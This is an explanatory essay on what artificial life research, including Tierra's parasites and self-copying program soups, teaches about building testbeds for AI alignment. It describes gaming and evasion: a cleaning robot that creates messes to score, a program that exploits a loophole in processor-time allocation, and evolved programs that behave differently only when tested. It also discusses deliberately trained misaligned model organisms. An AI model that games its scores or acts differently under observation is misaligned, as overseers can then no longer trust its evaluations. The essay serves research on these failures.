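# What artificial life research teaches about building open-ended testbeds for AI alignment

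## Artificial life, open-endedness and the idea of an alignment testbed

Artificial life researchers study life-like processes by building them, most often in software. Since around 1990 they have made simulated worlds in which small programs, virtual creatures or robot controllers reproduce, compete for scarce resources and change over many generations without a script. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Alignment researchers want testbeds, which are artificial environments built to provoke, observe and measure a behavior under known conditions. Much of the behavior they want to observe is behavior that nobody asked for, and artificial life researchers have decades of experience with worlds that produce it.

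### How evolution runs in a computer

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and competition. It therefore doesn't depend on any particular chemistry, and a computer can supply all three conditions. The program copies a data structure that serves as a genome, changes some of its elements at random, and lets some of the copies reproduce while others disappear. Digital evolution repeats this loop for many generations on programs, bodies or controllers.

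Experimenters differ in how they choose which copies reproduce. Engineers usually write a fitness function, a score that ranks the candidates. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, the goal is a stable gait for a legged robot, and the obvious score is how far the robot walks before it falls. The program tests each controller in the population, breeds from the ones that got farthest, and repeats the process with their offspring. Horse breeders do the same when they mate their fastest animals, but they use their own judgment instead of a formula.

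Selection can also work without a score. One example, small enough to follow completely, is the world A. K. Dewdney described in *Scientific American* in 1989. Its bugs cannot sense anything and wander about eating bacteria, as Wiegand recounts in *Dewdney's BugWorld*. The web article *Simulated Evolution* gives all the numbers for a later version. Each microbe has eight genes, which are probabilities that add up to one and set how likely it is at each time step to go straight, veer slightly, turn hard or reverse. A portion of food provides 150 units of energy. Staying alive uses 4 units a step, and turning uses extra, up to 8 units for a full reversal. A microbe dies when its energy drops below zero. One that is old enough and has 1,000 units can reproduce, sharing its energy with offspring whose genes differ slightly from its own.

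One portion of food lasts a microbe 37 steps if it runs straight, but only 12 if it reverses at every step. Straight runners also get away from the crowd, which matters once the population has eaten everything nearby. When food is spread evenly, the population therefore comes to consist of microbes that travel in long straight lines. This happens through changes in the mix of genomes in the population. Individual microbes don't learn, and their genes stay fixed for life.

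This program doesn't score its microbes. *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995) describes a similar model, in which survival and reproduction are an implicit function of the agents' metabolism and their success at finding resources. The experimenter still influences the outcome a great deal by deciding how much energy food provides and where it grows. When most of the food grows in a small rectangle, the microbes there evolve to spin in tight circles, which keeps them from leaving. When it grows along lines, they almost lose the ability to turn. When it comes from isolated pairs of cells, a microbe that shuttles between the two cells gets all the food. The gene for reversing therefore becomes common, even though reversing uses a lot of energy and selection removes the gene in the other layouts.

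That influence is loose, though. *Simulated Evolution* also describes a failed attempt to make the reversal gene useful, with a patch of food that drifted across the world between two toxic bands. The microbes were meant to reverse now and then to keep pace with the patch, but they mostly evolved strings of small turns that used little energy. Reading the code carefully will not always reveal such outcomes beforehand. Lehman and colleagues point out that, by a well-known result in computer science, the outcome of many programs cannot be predicted without running them.

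### Three levels of objectives

Behavior is misaligned when it serves a goal or score that conflicts with what the designer intended. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, divide the path from intention to behavior into three levels. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter has in mind, including the usually unstated wish that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentives* are the pressure the algorithm actually applies, such as a fitness function or the need to survive. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agent, if it can learn, in effect pursues.

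Their worked example is biological evolution, which they treat as if someone had started it to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet human intelligence appeared. Humans do not try to maximize their number of descendants. They feel hunger and sexual desire, which led to food and children often enough in their ancestors' environment. That environment has since changed. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

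A specification is faulty when the algorithm rewards something other than what the designer wants. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, discusses a robot that is supposed to clean an office and earns fitness for every mess it cleans up. It can raise its score by making new messes to clean up. Scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. The robot's behavior fits its score perfectly, and the designer can in principle fix the problem by writing a better score.

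A better score would not have helped with the gap between what the algorithm rewards and what the agent pursues. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this gap with the human taste for sugar. People evolved to like sugar because eating it was advantageous, and they still like it where it no longer is. As long as the craving and reproductive success went together, selection acted the same way on an organism that wanted sugar and one that wanted descendants. An observer could have told them apart only by putting them somewhere the two desires led to different actions. A test world whose conditions never change therefore cannot expose such a gap.

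Ecoffet and colleagues reach a conclusion about the gap between what the designer wants and what the agent pursues that is hard to reconcile with much alignment research. Humans used their reason, which evolved because it helped them survive, to question their own desires and build institutions that serve other ends. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans "transcending" the incentive that produced them. If the ideal objective was beneficial intelligence, humans came closer to it by departing from what evolution rewarded.

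The example is limited evidence because it is a single case, the three researchers stipulated the ideal objective, and the beings who judge the outcome to be good are themselves the outcome. It gives no reason to think that an AI system that abandoned its incentives would move toward human values rather than away from them, and Ecoffet and colleagues list that as an open question. But the example does show that knowing an agent departs from its score is not enough to know whether it departs from what the designer wanted.

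Alignment is harder to define in worlds without a score. Sheth and colleagues argue that it cannot mean matching behavior to a fixed reward there, since no such reward exists. An organism that thrives in a way its designer never imagined may be doing just what the conditions favor, and whether it is misaligned depends on how definite the designer's intention was.

Observers can also easily see agent incentives where there are none. An agent is goal-directed, in a usefully strict sense, when the best way to predict its actions across varied circumstances is to name an outcome it brings about. A microbe spinning in the food-rich rectangle does not meet this definition, though it looks as if it wants to stay. It has no senses and would go on spinning if the food moved elsewhere.

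### Why let misaligned behavior arise by itself

The quickest way to get misaligned behavior for study is to train it into a model on purpose. Alignment researchers call the result a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 research proposal from the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that training a model to deceive people can show that deception is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. The evidence is stronger if the behavior appears in a training setup that merely makes it easy to find, stronger still if it appears under ordinary training, and strongest if it appears even though the developers trained against it. The proposal suggests judging how far off a failure is by how much unrealistic steering it takes to produce.

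A second reason for caution is that how researchers install a behavior affects what they then find out about it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a set of false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They built 61 models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to detect the quirks from the models' internal activity. Success depended strongly on the training method. A quirk was often harder to detect when they had worked it into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault would get in, than when they had added it afterwards.

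Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, looked instead at how training a model to follow a hidden rule damages its other abilities. They compared 80 published models that other researchers had trained to follow such rules, for example about whether to buy a car, with the original model. On a scale where 100% matches the original, the trained models scored 85.7% for the quality of ordinary conversation and 46.7% for the naturalness of their written reasoning. Retraining with another method repaired much of this damage. The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words.

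Szablewski and colleagues give reason to think that installing a behavior artificially makes detection look too easy, while Wang and colleagues show that clumsy installation can make it look too hard. Researchers could correct for this bias if they knew its direction, but the direction seems to vary with the method, the model and the tool. This is a good argument for also studying behavior that nobody installed.

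The counterargument is that researchers know what a fault is when they plant it themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses trained-in misalignment because the naturally occurring kind is so hard to evaluate, since the ground truth is often unknown and other variables are difficult to control. Researchers who wait for a fault to arise have to identify it by observation, so the testbed's world has to make observation easy.

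A testbed also has to make misbehavior possible by giving agents some options that the designer would rather they did not take. Many simulated worlds do not do this. Lehman notes that evolved robots nearly always live in bare enclosures that hold only walls and the objects needed for the task, because anything richer is harder to model and slower to simulate. If the enclosure has no vase, the fact that a robot never breaks one doesn't show whether it would avoid doing so.

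Besides offering options, a testbed needs some pressure, such as scarce food, rivals or a score, that makes an undesirable option worth taking. Researchers must also be able to reconstruct what happened. Software is well suited to this because a program can log every action and birth. *Open-Ended Evolution* (2022), an entry in the artificial life community's online encyclopedia, mentions how easy it is to record the whole family tree of a simulated population, which field biologists cannot do for wild ones.

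### Open-endedness, realism and controllability

Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing new kinds of things. Researchers have not agreed on a much more exact definition. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, distinguish several kinds, deny that any single test covers them all, and concede that their own requirement of "interesting" novelty is subjective. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the concept relative to an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce next. The system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to that observer. They are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, some later products will be harder to predict. They are learnable if studying a longer stretch of the system's history improves the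 predictions. A television showing random static is not novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise there is nothing left to learn. A television that somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels is not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next. Most artificial worlds eventually stop producing new kinds of things. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, says that Tierra and Avida, two of the best-known, produced a rich diversity of organisms at first and then petered out.

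Realism is how closely a test world's agents, options and stakes match those of real use. The microbes score close to zero, while a language model with an email account and a budget scores much higher, so its behavior is better evidence about deployed systems.

Controllability is how far an experimenter can fix, vary, repeat and inspect what happens. Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that requires a lot of control. The experimenter runs a world for a set time, splits it into identical copies, gives each copy a new stream of random numbers, and sees how far they drift apart. Behavior that appears in most of the copies is probably due to their shared history or the rules, while chance plays a larger part in behavior that appears in only one. Open-endedness makes such experiments harder because, as Sheth and colleagues warn, small early differences can cascade until two runs have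 little in common. Researchers disagree about whether a system can be both creative and controllable.

Four questions help show what we can learn from any of these worlds: who set the goal, what emerged, what caused it, and whether it repeats. No one gave the microbes a goal, although the programmer chose the penalty for turning and the places where food grows. In the food-rich rectangle, they evolved to spin. The cause is fairly clear, because the rules for moving and eating are the same in every layout, and when three layouts sit side by side in a mixed world, three populations evolve, each with habits that suit its own area. The evidence on repetition is thinner. *Simulated Evolution* describes what typically happens but doesn't report the number of independent runs, meaning complete repetitions from a fresh random start, so we can't tell how often a population turns out differently.

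## Tierra: parasites among self-copying programs

The food-seeking microbes of the last section cannot copy themselves. The simulator copies each one, in the same way, once it has enough energy. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted a world whose creatures did their own copying. Ray (1991) argues in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that a simulator that does the copying must also contain the rules of selection, which leaves evolution no room to produce ways of living that the programmer never thought of. His creatures are therefore short computer programs that copy themselves. He called their world Tierra, Spanish for Earth.

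### The soup, the slicer and the reaper

Tierra's programs are stored in a block of memory called the "soup", which has room for 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a stretch of the soup and has its own simulated processor, with four registers that hold one number each and an instruction pointer that marks the next instruction. Programs compete for processor time, which Ray compares to energy, and for memory, which he compares to space.

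Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any random change breaks it. Ray made two changes to get around this. He kept the language very small, with 32 instructions of five bits each. In most machine languages, instructions contain numbers, and each possible number in effect makes a different instruction. Counted this way, one version of the language used in Core War, a game in which programs compete for memory, has about 100 billion instructions. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers. A program that needs the number 4 has to set a register to zero, flip its lowest bit to get 1, and shift the result left twice.

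His other change was to have programs refer to places in memory by label instead of by numerical address. The labels are patterns made from two of the 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, which do nothing when executed. When a processor reaches a jump followed by 0001, it searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues executing from there. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind to each other by matching shapes, without using coordinates. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions, several times the length of a program, so it can easily end in a neighboring program's code.

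The "slicer" gives each program in turn a short time on its processor. Ray can make all turns equally long, which favors small programs, or make them proportional to a program's size, which is meant to favor neither large nor small programs. When the soup is about 80% full, the "reaper" starts killing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join the queue at the bottom. An error, such as a search that finds no match, can move a program up one place, and success at either of two difficult instructions can move it down one place. Programs therefore tend to die as they age, and sooner if they are faulty.

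Tierra introduces mutations in three ways. It flips one random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally produce the wrong result. For example, an instruction that should add 1 to a register may add 2 or nothing.

### How one flipped bit makes a parasite

Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand, originally to debug the simulator, whereas later experimenters obtained self-copying programs from random code. The ancestor is 80 instructions long. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a longer account by Ray, includes the full listing. The pattern 1111 marks the beginning of the program, 1110 marks the end, and 1100 marks the start of the copying routine.

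The ancestor first searches backward for 1111, which marks its beginning, and stores that address. Then it searches forward for 1110, which marks its end, and subtracts the two addresses to get its size, 80 instructions. It requests a free block of memory of that size and calls the copying routine by searching for 1100. The routine copies one instruction at a time until all 80 are copied, then returns. A final instruction gives the daughter its own processor, and the mother starts on the next copy. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. Starting from one ancestor, the soup typically fills with about 375 programs by the time the system has executed 400,000 instructions.

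The label of the copying routine occupies instructions 40 to 43. If a mutation flips the lowest bit of instruction 42, the label changes from 1100 to 1110, which is the pattern for the end of the program. A program born with this error searches forward for its end and stops at the false label, well short of the real one at 75 to 78. It calculates its size as 45, including one spacer instruction after the label, so it requests memory for 45 instructions. Its daughter receives only instructions 0 to 44 and lacks nearly all of the copying routine.

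The daughter can't reproduce alone. It can measure itself and obtain memory, but it finds no 1100 in its own code. If an intact program is within range, the search succeeds there, and the daughter's processor starts running the neighbor's copying routine. The routine copies whatever the processor's registers point to, and these registers hold the daughter's address and size. It therefore produces another 45-instruction program, and control then returns to the daughter. The false end label now sits at the real end, so the descendants measure themselves correctly. (The mutant mother also depends on its neighbors, because it can't find its own copying routine without the label.) Ray calls the 45-instruction program a parasite.

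This accident is more likely than it looks. Each birth requires copying 80 instructions, so at Ray's rates roughly one birth in 12 to 31 has a copying error, which can fall on any of 400 bits. The bit in instruction 42 should therefore flip about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births, or once in 4 to 10 million executed instructions, and background mutations shorten the wait. Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million instructions. In the separate run that Standish analyzed in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, a 45-instruction program appeared after about two million.

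### Immunity, hijacking and cheating

A parasite has little more than half as much code to copy as its host, so it can replicate almost twice as fast, as Ray notes in *parasites* (1996). It harms the host only by competing for room, and does not damage its code or take its processor. When Ray switched mutation off to study the two populations without further evolution, they rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the reaper removed them, and the hosts then recovered.

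With mutation on, some hosts became resistant. Ray tested one resistant type, 79 instructions long, by placing a single parasite between two hosts of that type. The parasite reproduced a little and died out, although it could coexist indefinitely with the ancestor. Resistant hosts dominated some soups for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing. Occasionally, parasites of 51 instructions managed to invade. In one of these, seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced a single instruction of the original parasite. Ray tried fourteen other 51-instruction types against the same host, and all failed to invade. These trials are good evidence that hosts became resistant and that a parasite overcame the resistance, but Ray doesn't explain how either happened.

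Ray explains the next development, the hyper-parasite. One example is the same length as the ancestor and differs from it in 19 instructions. When its copying routine finishes, it jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the caller. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy, which loads its own address and size into the registers of whatever processor is running the code. A parasite's processor that enters this code never returns to the parasite and copies the hyper-parasite from then on. The hyper-parasite can use both processors to produce two daughters at once, as Ray describes in *hyper-parasites* (1996), and the parasites go extinct.

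That leaves a soup full of closely related programs, among which Ray found a 61-instruction type that reproduces only in groups. To measure itself again, it jumps to a label at the end of its code instead of the beginning. If a similar program lies directly before it in memory, the search finds that neighbor's end label, and execution continues past the neighbor's end into the program's own beginning. Without such a neighbor, the program fails. Ray thinks the arrangement spread because it allows shorter code. These programs are 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because their labels have three instructions instead of four. Three-instruction labels allow only eight patterns, and using a neighbor's labels eases this shortage.

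Cheats then invade the groups. One of them, 27 instructions long, sits between two cooperating programs and catches the processor as it passes from one to the other. It loads its own address and size into the registers, then sends the processor into the next program after the step where that program measures itself, so the program's code copies the cheat instead.

The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions. Ray could analyze it because the simulator automatically saved each new genotype that bred true, along with its parent's name. He could then put any saved program into a fresh soup with other programs he chose. In one experiment he started with 20 size classes of hosts, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest were left. When he repeated it with one parasite type added, 16 classes survived, counting the parasite. The difference is striking, but it comes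 from a single comparison. Ray doesn't report how many of his runs got as far as cooperation and cheating, so the later steps may be much less regular than the first.

### The memory rule behind the parasites

Only the program that owns a block of memory in Tierra may write to it, but any program may read or execute the code there. Ray protected memory against writing because programs in Core War and similar worlds destroy one another on contact. Every relationship just described depends on programs being able to read and execute each other's code. The parasite runs its host's routine, the hyper-parasite captures a processor that has entered its code, and cooperating programs pass execution back and forth across their boundaries. If Tierra had forbidden programs to execute each other's code, the flipped bit in instruction 42 would have produced only a sterile program.

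*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) describes Evita, a similar world in which self-copying programs live on a grid and cannot use each other's code. All the significant adaptation in Evita consists of copying faster, and most of it happens at the very start of the run. This gives some idea of what difference it makes that Tierra's programs can use each other's code, but the two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test of that rule.

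Ray gave programs permission to execute each other's code, which parasites rely on, although he did not write a parasite himself. He acknowledges that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible. Researchers who see exploitation emerge in a test world should find out which permission it relied on, and whether the real system they care about grants the same one.

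Programs also evolved to exploit an unintended loophole in the slicer. In a run of 15 billion instructions, the slicer gave each program processor time in proportion to its size, so that size would bring no advantage. But the system measured size by the memory a program had reserved. One program present at the end of the run was only 36 instructions long but reserved space for 72, so it received twice the processor time its length warranted. It also copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, while the ancestor copies one. Human programmers use the same technique to reduce overhead. Ray found both adaptations by examining the program after the run.

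### Does a parasite have a goal?

Ray describes the creatures as if they had intentions. They "invent their own games", and a parasite calls its host's routine expecting to get control back. But the strict definition of goal-directedness depends on how well such descriptions predict behavior, and by that standard the parasite has no goal. "It is trying to reproduce" predicts its behavior well beside an ancestor but badly beside a hyper-parasite, where it makes exactly the same call and its processor then goes on copying a competitor. When the parasite is alone, it repeats a futile call until the reaper removes it. Its 45 instructions and the code around it predict all three cases.

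The lineage is a somewhat better candidate, because when hosts became resistant, a new kind of parasite appeared that could still reproduce, which looks like persistence toward an end. But as with the microbes, the mix of programs changed without any single program changing its behavior to overcome the resistance.

Whether the parasites are misaligned depends on what Ray wanted. He wanted structures that nobody had designed, so by that measure they were a success. The program that reserved double its memory is closer to misalignment, specifically specification gaming, because it defeated the evident purpose of a rule. In the three-level scheme of Ecoffet and colleagues, Tierra has an ideal objective, which is what Ray wanted, and an explicit incentive, which is the rules of survival, but its programs don't learn and so have no incentives of their own. Tierra can therefore show how a designer's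 intention and the actual selection pressure diverge, but not what an agent does when it has learned a goal that differs from both.

Freeloading, hijacking and cheating all arose in Tierra without planning, deception or any model of the victim. Seeing these behaviors in a population of more capable agents therefore isn't enough to show that the agents plan or deceive, though Tierra gives no reason to think they don't.

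Ray quotes Peter Cariani, a theorist of emergence, who argued that systems that develop their own criteria for selection would be of little use for human purposes, because those criteria "might well diverge" from ours. This is close to the alignment problem, but Ray saw developing such criteria as an achievement, and as the hardest kind of emergence to produce.

### Why Ray simulated a computer

Ray gives three reasons for not letting his programs evolve in the machine code of a real computer. The most urgent is safety, because evolving machine code might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. The second is that programs tied to one type of processor become obsolete along with it. The third, which he concedes might make the other two moot, is that real machine code is so brittle that it might hardly evolve at all.

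On the real computer, a Tierran program is only data, which Ray considers no more dangerous than a text file. His later account says the organisms "can not escape". The claim rests on the language having no instruction that opens a file or sends a message, and a mutation can only turn one of its 32 instructions into another. This is a much stronger barrier than a rule telling programs to stay inside, because they have no way to break it. Test worlds connected to the live internet lack this barrier, and containment failed in them several times in 2026.

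The argument still rests on the simulator's design, and it assumes that the simulator works as its author believes. The program that reserved double its memory is a reason to be careful with that assumption, although that mistake wasted only some processor time inside the soup.

### Where the novelty ran out

Ray hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. He reasoned that each new kind of creature changes the conditions for all the others, so diversity should lead to more diversity. But his own results showed signs of a limit. He repeated runs that selected for small size, changing only the seed of the random number generator. In each run, programs shrank to a size they could not get below, however long the run continued. That minimum was 22 instructions in one run and 27 and 30 in others. The 22-instruction program executed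 146 instructions to make its first copy, against the ancestor's 839, a 5.75-fold improvement in efficiency. In long runs that favored no size, programs of around 80 instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million executed instructions, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. After that, the dominant sizes never rose substantially, except in communities that died out.

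To find out whether evolution in such systems keeps going, Bedau and colleagues gave each genotype $i$ a counter, $a_i(t)$, that goes up by one for each time step the genotype exists. The sum over all genotypes present, $A(t)=\sum_i a_i(t)$, is the cumulative activity, which rises when there are more genotypes or when they last longer. Because some genotypes would last a long time by luck, the researchers also ran a neutral version of each world, with the same birth and mutation rates but randomly chosen parents. Activity in the real runs was far above the neutral level, so adaptation contributed to it. But activity in these runs showed no long-term upward trend, while in the fossil record, measured for families of organisms instead of genotypes, it rose faster than linearly.

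Bedau and colleagues got this result from Evita and a world of foraging agents, both deliberately lacking rich interactions. They only conjectured that it would hold for Tierra, though people often cite it as a finding about Tierra. A year later, in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard applied related measures to Echo, a world whose agents can fight, trade and mate, and found that diversity stayed bounded there too. They suspected that no artificial system yet matched the unbounded growth in the fossil record. However, a system can pass the test without being very impressive, as the toy models Maley built in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* eventually did.

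Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs, based on how much of their code matters to their behavior. If $\omega$ is the number of programs of length $\ell$ that behave identically, the complexity is $C=\ell-\log_{32}\omega$, in units of instructions. For example, if 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything without changing its behavior, then $\omega=32^{20}$ and the complexity is 60. To decide which programs behaved identically, Standish pitted the programs from a run of six billion instructions against each other in pairs and grouped those that interacted in the same way. This left 26 types. He then estimated $\omega$ for each type by sampling its mutants, which took nearly eight years of processor time spread over many machines.

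Program length grew from 80 to 526 instructions during the run, but complexity did not grow. The ancestor's complexity was about 70, the highest of all 26 programs. A program of 397 instructions that appeared after 3.3 billion executed instructions had a complexity of about 34, so more than 90% of its length made no difference to how it behaved. This is one run, and Standish allows that complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused code. He also notes that complexity and novelty are different, though a system stuck at low complexity should eventually run out of new forms. The result is still the most direct evidence available here. It goes against Ray's expectation because Tierra has the interactions between creatures that Evita lacks.

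The usual explanation is that the programs adapt quickly to a simple environment and exhaust what it offers. If so, changing the environment is likely to reveal more kinds of misbehavior than running a world like Tierra for longer. Ray tried to do that by exposing the programs to the varied conditions of the Internet, but his team had not achieved growth in complexity by the time Standish wrote. Complexity did grow in Avida, a system inspired by Tierra, where programs received extra processor time for completing a series of arithmetic tasks. That reward brought back the kind of experimenter's score that Ray had set out to avoid.

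## Random program soups and Core War: finding the cause of an emergent result

Ray started Tierra with a self-copying program that he had written by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead filled a computer's memory with random bytes. Programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over, although no score rewarded them for it. The researchers proposed an explanation, but in July 2026 two of them and new colleagues published a re-test that overturned much of it, though the takeovers are not in doubt.

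### How programs interact in the soup

The soup holds 131,072 ($2^{17}$) programs, each of which starts as 64 random bytes. They run in BFF, an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language. BFF has ten instructions. Four move two pointers, called heads, left or right along the memory. Two add one to the byte under the first head or subtract one from it, and two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's. The last two are brackets, which mark a loop that repeats until the byte under the first head is zero. The other 246 of a byte's 256 possible values do nothing when executed.

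The simulator picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, and runs the combined 128 bytes from the beginning for up to 8,192 steps. Then it cuts the result in the middle and returns both halves to the soup. Code and data are the same bytes, so a run usually changes both programs. The simulator also mutates a few bytes at random, but it never copies or removes a program, so a program can spread only by overwriting its partner.

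One copier from these runs does this with a loop of five instructions. Both heads start on its first byte. The loop moves the second head one place to the left, which on the first pass takes it around to the far end of the joined memory. It then copies the byte under the first head to that place, moves the first head one place to the right, and repeats. The program's first byte therefore lands in the partner's last position, and its second byte in the position before that. After 64 passes, a reversed copy of the program has replaced the partner's code. The reversed copy works just as well because this program reads the same in both directions.

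Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers with a measure they call high-order entropy, $H-K/n$. Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the soup's individual bytes, which is high when many values are about equally common, and $n$ is the number of bytes. $K$ is the length of the shortest description of the whole soup, which they estimated with a compression program. Random bytes score near zero because they don't compress. A soup full of copies scores much higher because it compresses well even though its bytes are still varied. The score jumped within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing, in 40% of 1,000 runs.

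### The first explanation and its gap

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether copiers were present in the random starting bytes or were produced later by mutation. They ran the soup 1,000 times for 128 epochs each and found takeovers in three runs. When they planted one handwritten copier, 22% of runs of the same length ended in a takeover, so a copier present at the start could have spread in that time. When they switched mutation off, takeovers were about as common as with it on. They concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

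They also tagged every byte with its origin. In one run, they traced the tags back to the first copier, which appeared at about epoch 2,355 as bytes passed from one program to another.

These controls are careful, but they don't show how soon a copier would have appeared if programs had not interacted. Each one measured takeover, which requires interaction, and none removed interaction. The tagged bytes can't establish this either, because they only show how one copier arose. Testing the causal claim requires knowing what would have happened without interaction.

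The same paper suggests that the appearance of self-replicators and their spread need separate explanations. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, a planted copier quickly took over, yet none arose from random bytes in billions of executions. The shortest copier the researchers wrote took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which is probably too long to arise by chance. SUBLEQ can in principle compute anything a computer can. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) presents a simple grid world that can also run any computation but provably cannot support self-replication beyond trivial copying. An expressive world may therefore be unable to produce the behavior of interest, and a researcher who sees nothing emerge should plant an example to check whether the world can support it.

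### Counting programs until the first copier

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that recognizes a copier before it has spread. The detector puts a candidate program in front of 64 random bytes and runs the pair. The contents of the second half then become the next candidate, which is put in front of fresh random bytes, and so on for five generations. The detector repeats the whole chain nine times and counts how many of the 64 positions come out consistently in at least three chains. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a copier. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the results hardly change for any value above about 20.

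This detector made it possible to compare the soup with a search that generates random programs and tests each one, with no interaction between them. Over 100 runs of the soup, the first copier appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so this counts as testing 5 million programs.

| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first copier |
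|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Choosing all byte values equally often is a poor way to write BFF programs, because only ten of the 256 values are instructions. A 64-byte program then contains two or three instructions on average, but a copying loop needs four or five. The value 64 helps because this version of BFF stores the heads' starting positions in the program, and heads that start 64 places apart point to matching places in the two 64-byte programs.

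Knierim and colleagues describe the last method as roughly 25 times more efficient than the soup, but that figure compares the method's 94,000 programs with the soup's 2.5 million interactions. Counting programs tested for both, as their other ratios do, gives a ratio of about 53.

One objection is that random sampling replaces every byte each time, while an interaction changes only about 1 or 2% of them. So the researchers also tried a random walk, which starts from random programs and repeatedly changes a small fraction of their bytes. With the best distribution and one byte in 200 changing at each step, the walk needed 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup. But the number depends heavily on the distribution. With all values equally likely and one byte in 100 changing, the walk needed 440 million, and with the soup's own byte frequencies it needed 19 million.

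So interaction helps compared with a search that uses no knowledge of the language, but it loses to a search designed with a little thought about which bytes matter. A defender of the 2024 paper could fairly object that the soup gets no such hint. However, the hint is little more than choosing with even odds between instructions and all other bytes, and Knierim and colleagues claim only that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search, which their numbers support.

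They also intervened in the soup to test whether interaction matters because it assembles copiers from pieces that earlier interactions put together. They canceled any interaction that joined such pieces beyond a set number of levels. Copiers still appeared, only somewhat later under the strictest limits that allowed copying at all, but they no longer took over. Interaction therefore explains the takeover, which random changes to separate programs could never produce, but it explains the first appearance of copiers no better than a good random search does.

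### Removing one suspected cause at a time

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related soup in which selection also favors a skill. The researchers used programs of 32 random bytes in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor. They divided the population into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to compute. A program that passes a test on its group's polynomial gets more opportunities to interact, but it still has to copy itself.

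The first copiers to spread filled all 32 bytes with copying code, which left no room for arithmetic. Compact copiers, built around an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. This also happened in 100 runs without tasks, apparently because mutations break compact copiers less often, so the tasks were not needed for the change. They probably did accelerate it, though. The change was slower without tasks, even though the control let every program interact at the maximum rate, which should have sped it up if anything.

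Then the researchers disabled the block-copy instruction and two similar instructions. Programs that copied one byte at a time in a loop consistently took over when there were tasks, but without tasks they still had not fully taken over after ten million epochs. The effect of the tasks therefore depends on what else the language offers, which a single comparison would have missed. In another control, the simulator did the copying and the population solved more of the hard polynomials, so programs evidently gained no problem-solving advantage from doing their own copying.

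Cicala and colleagues penalized programs for each step they used during a test by giving them fewer opportunities to interact. Many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer, but in a minority of runs they evolved to stop early only during the test. The test placed its input, a number from 0 to 15, in a part of the processor that always held zero during ordinary interactions, so a nonzero value there showed that a program was being tested. Across 800 runs, this behavior became more common as the penalty rose, but the correlation was weak (0.21). The researchers confirmed that the programs were responding to this cue by running each one in two settings that differed only in that value. These programs still computed the right answer, but anyone who watched only the test would have expected them to stop early in ordinary interactions too.

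### Digital Red Queen

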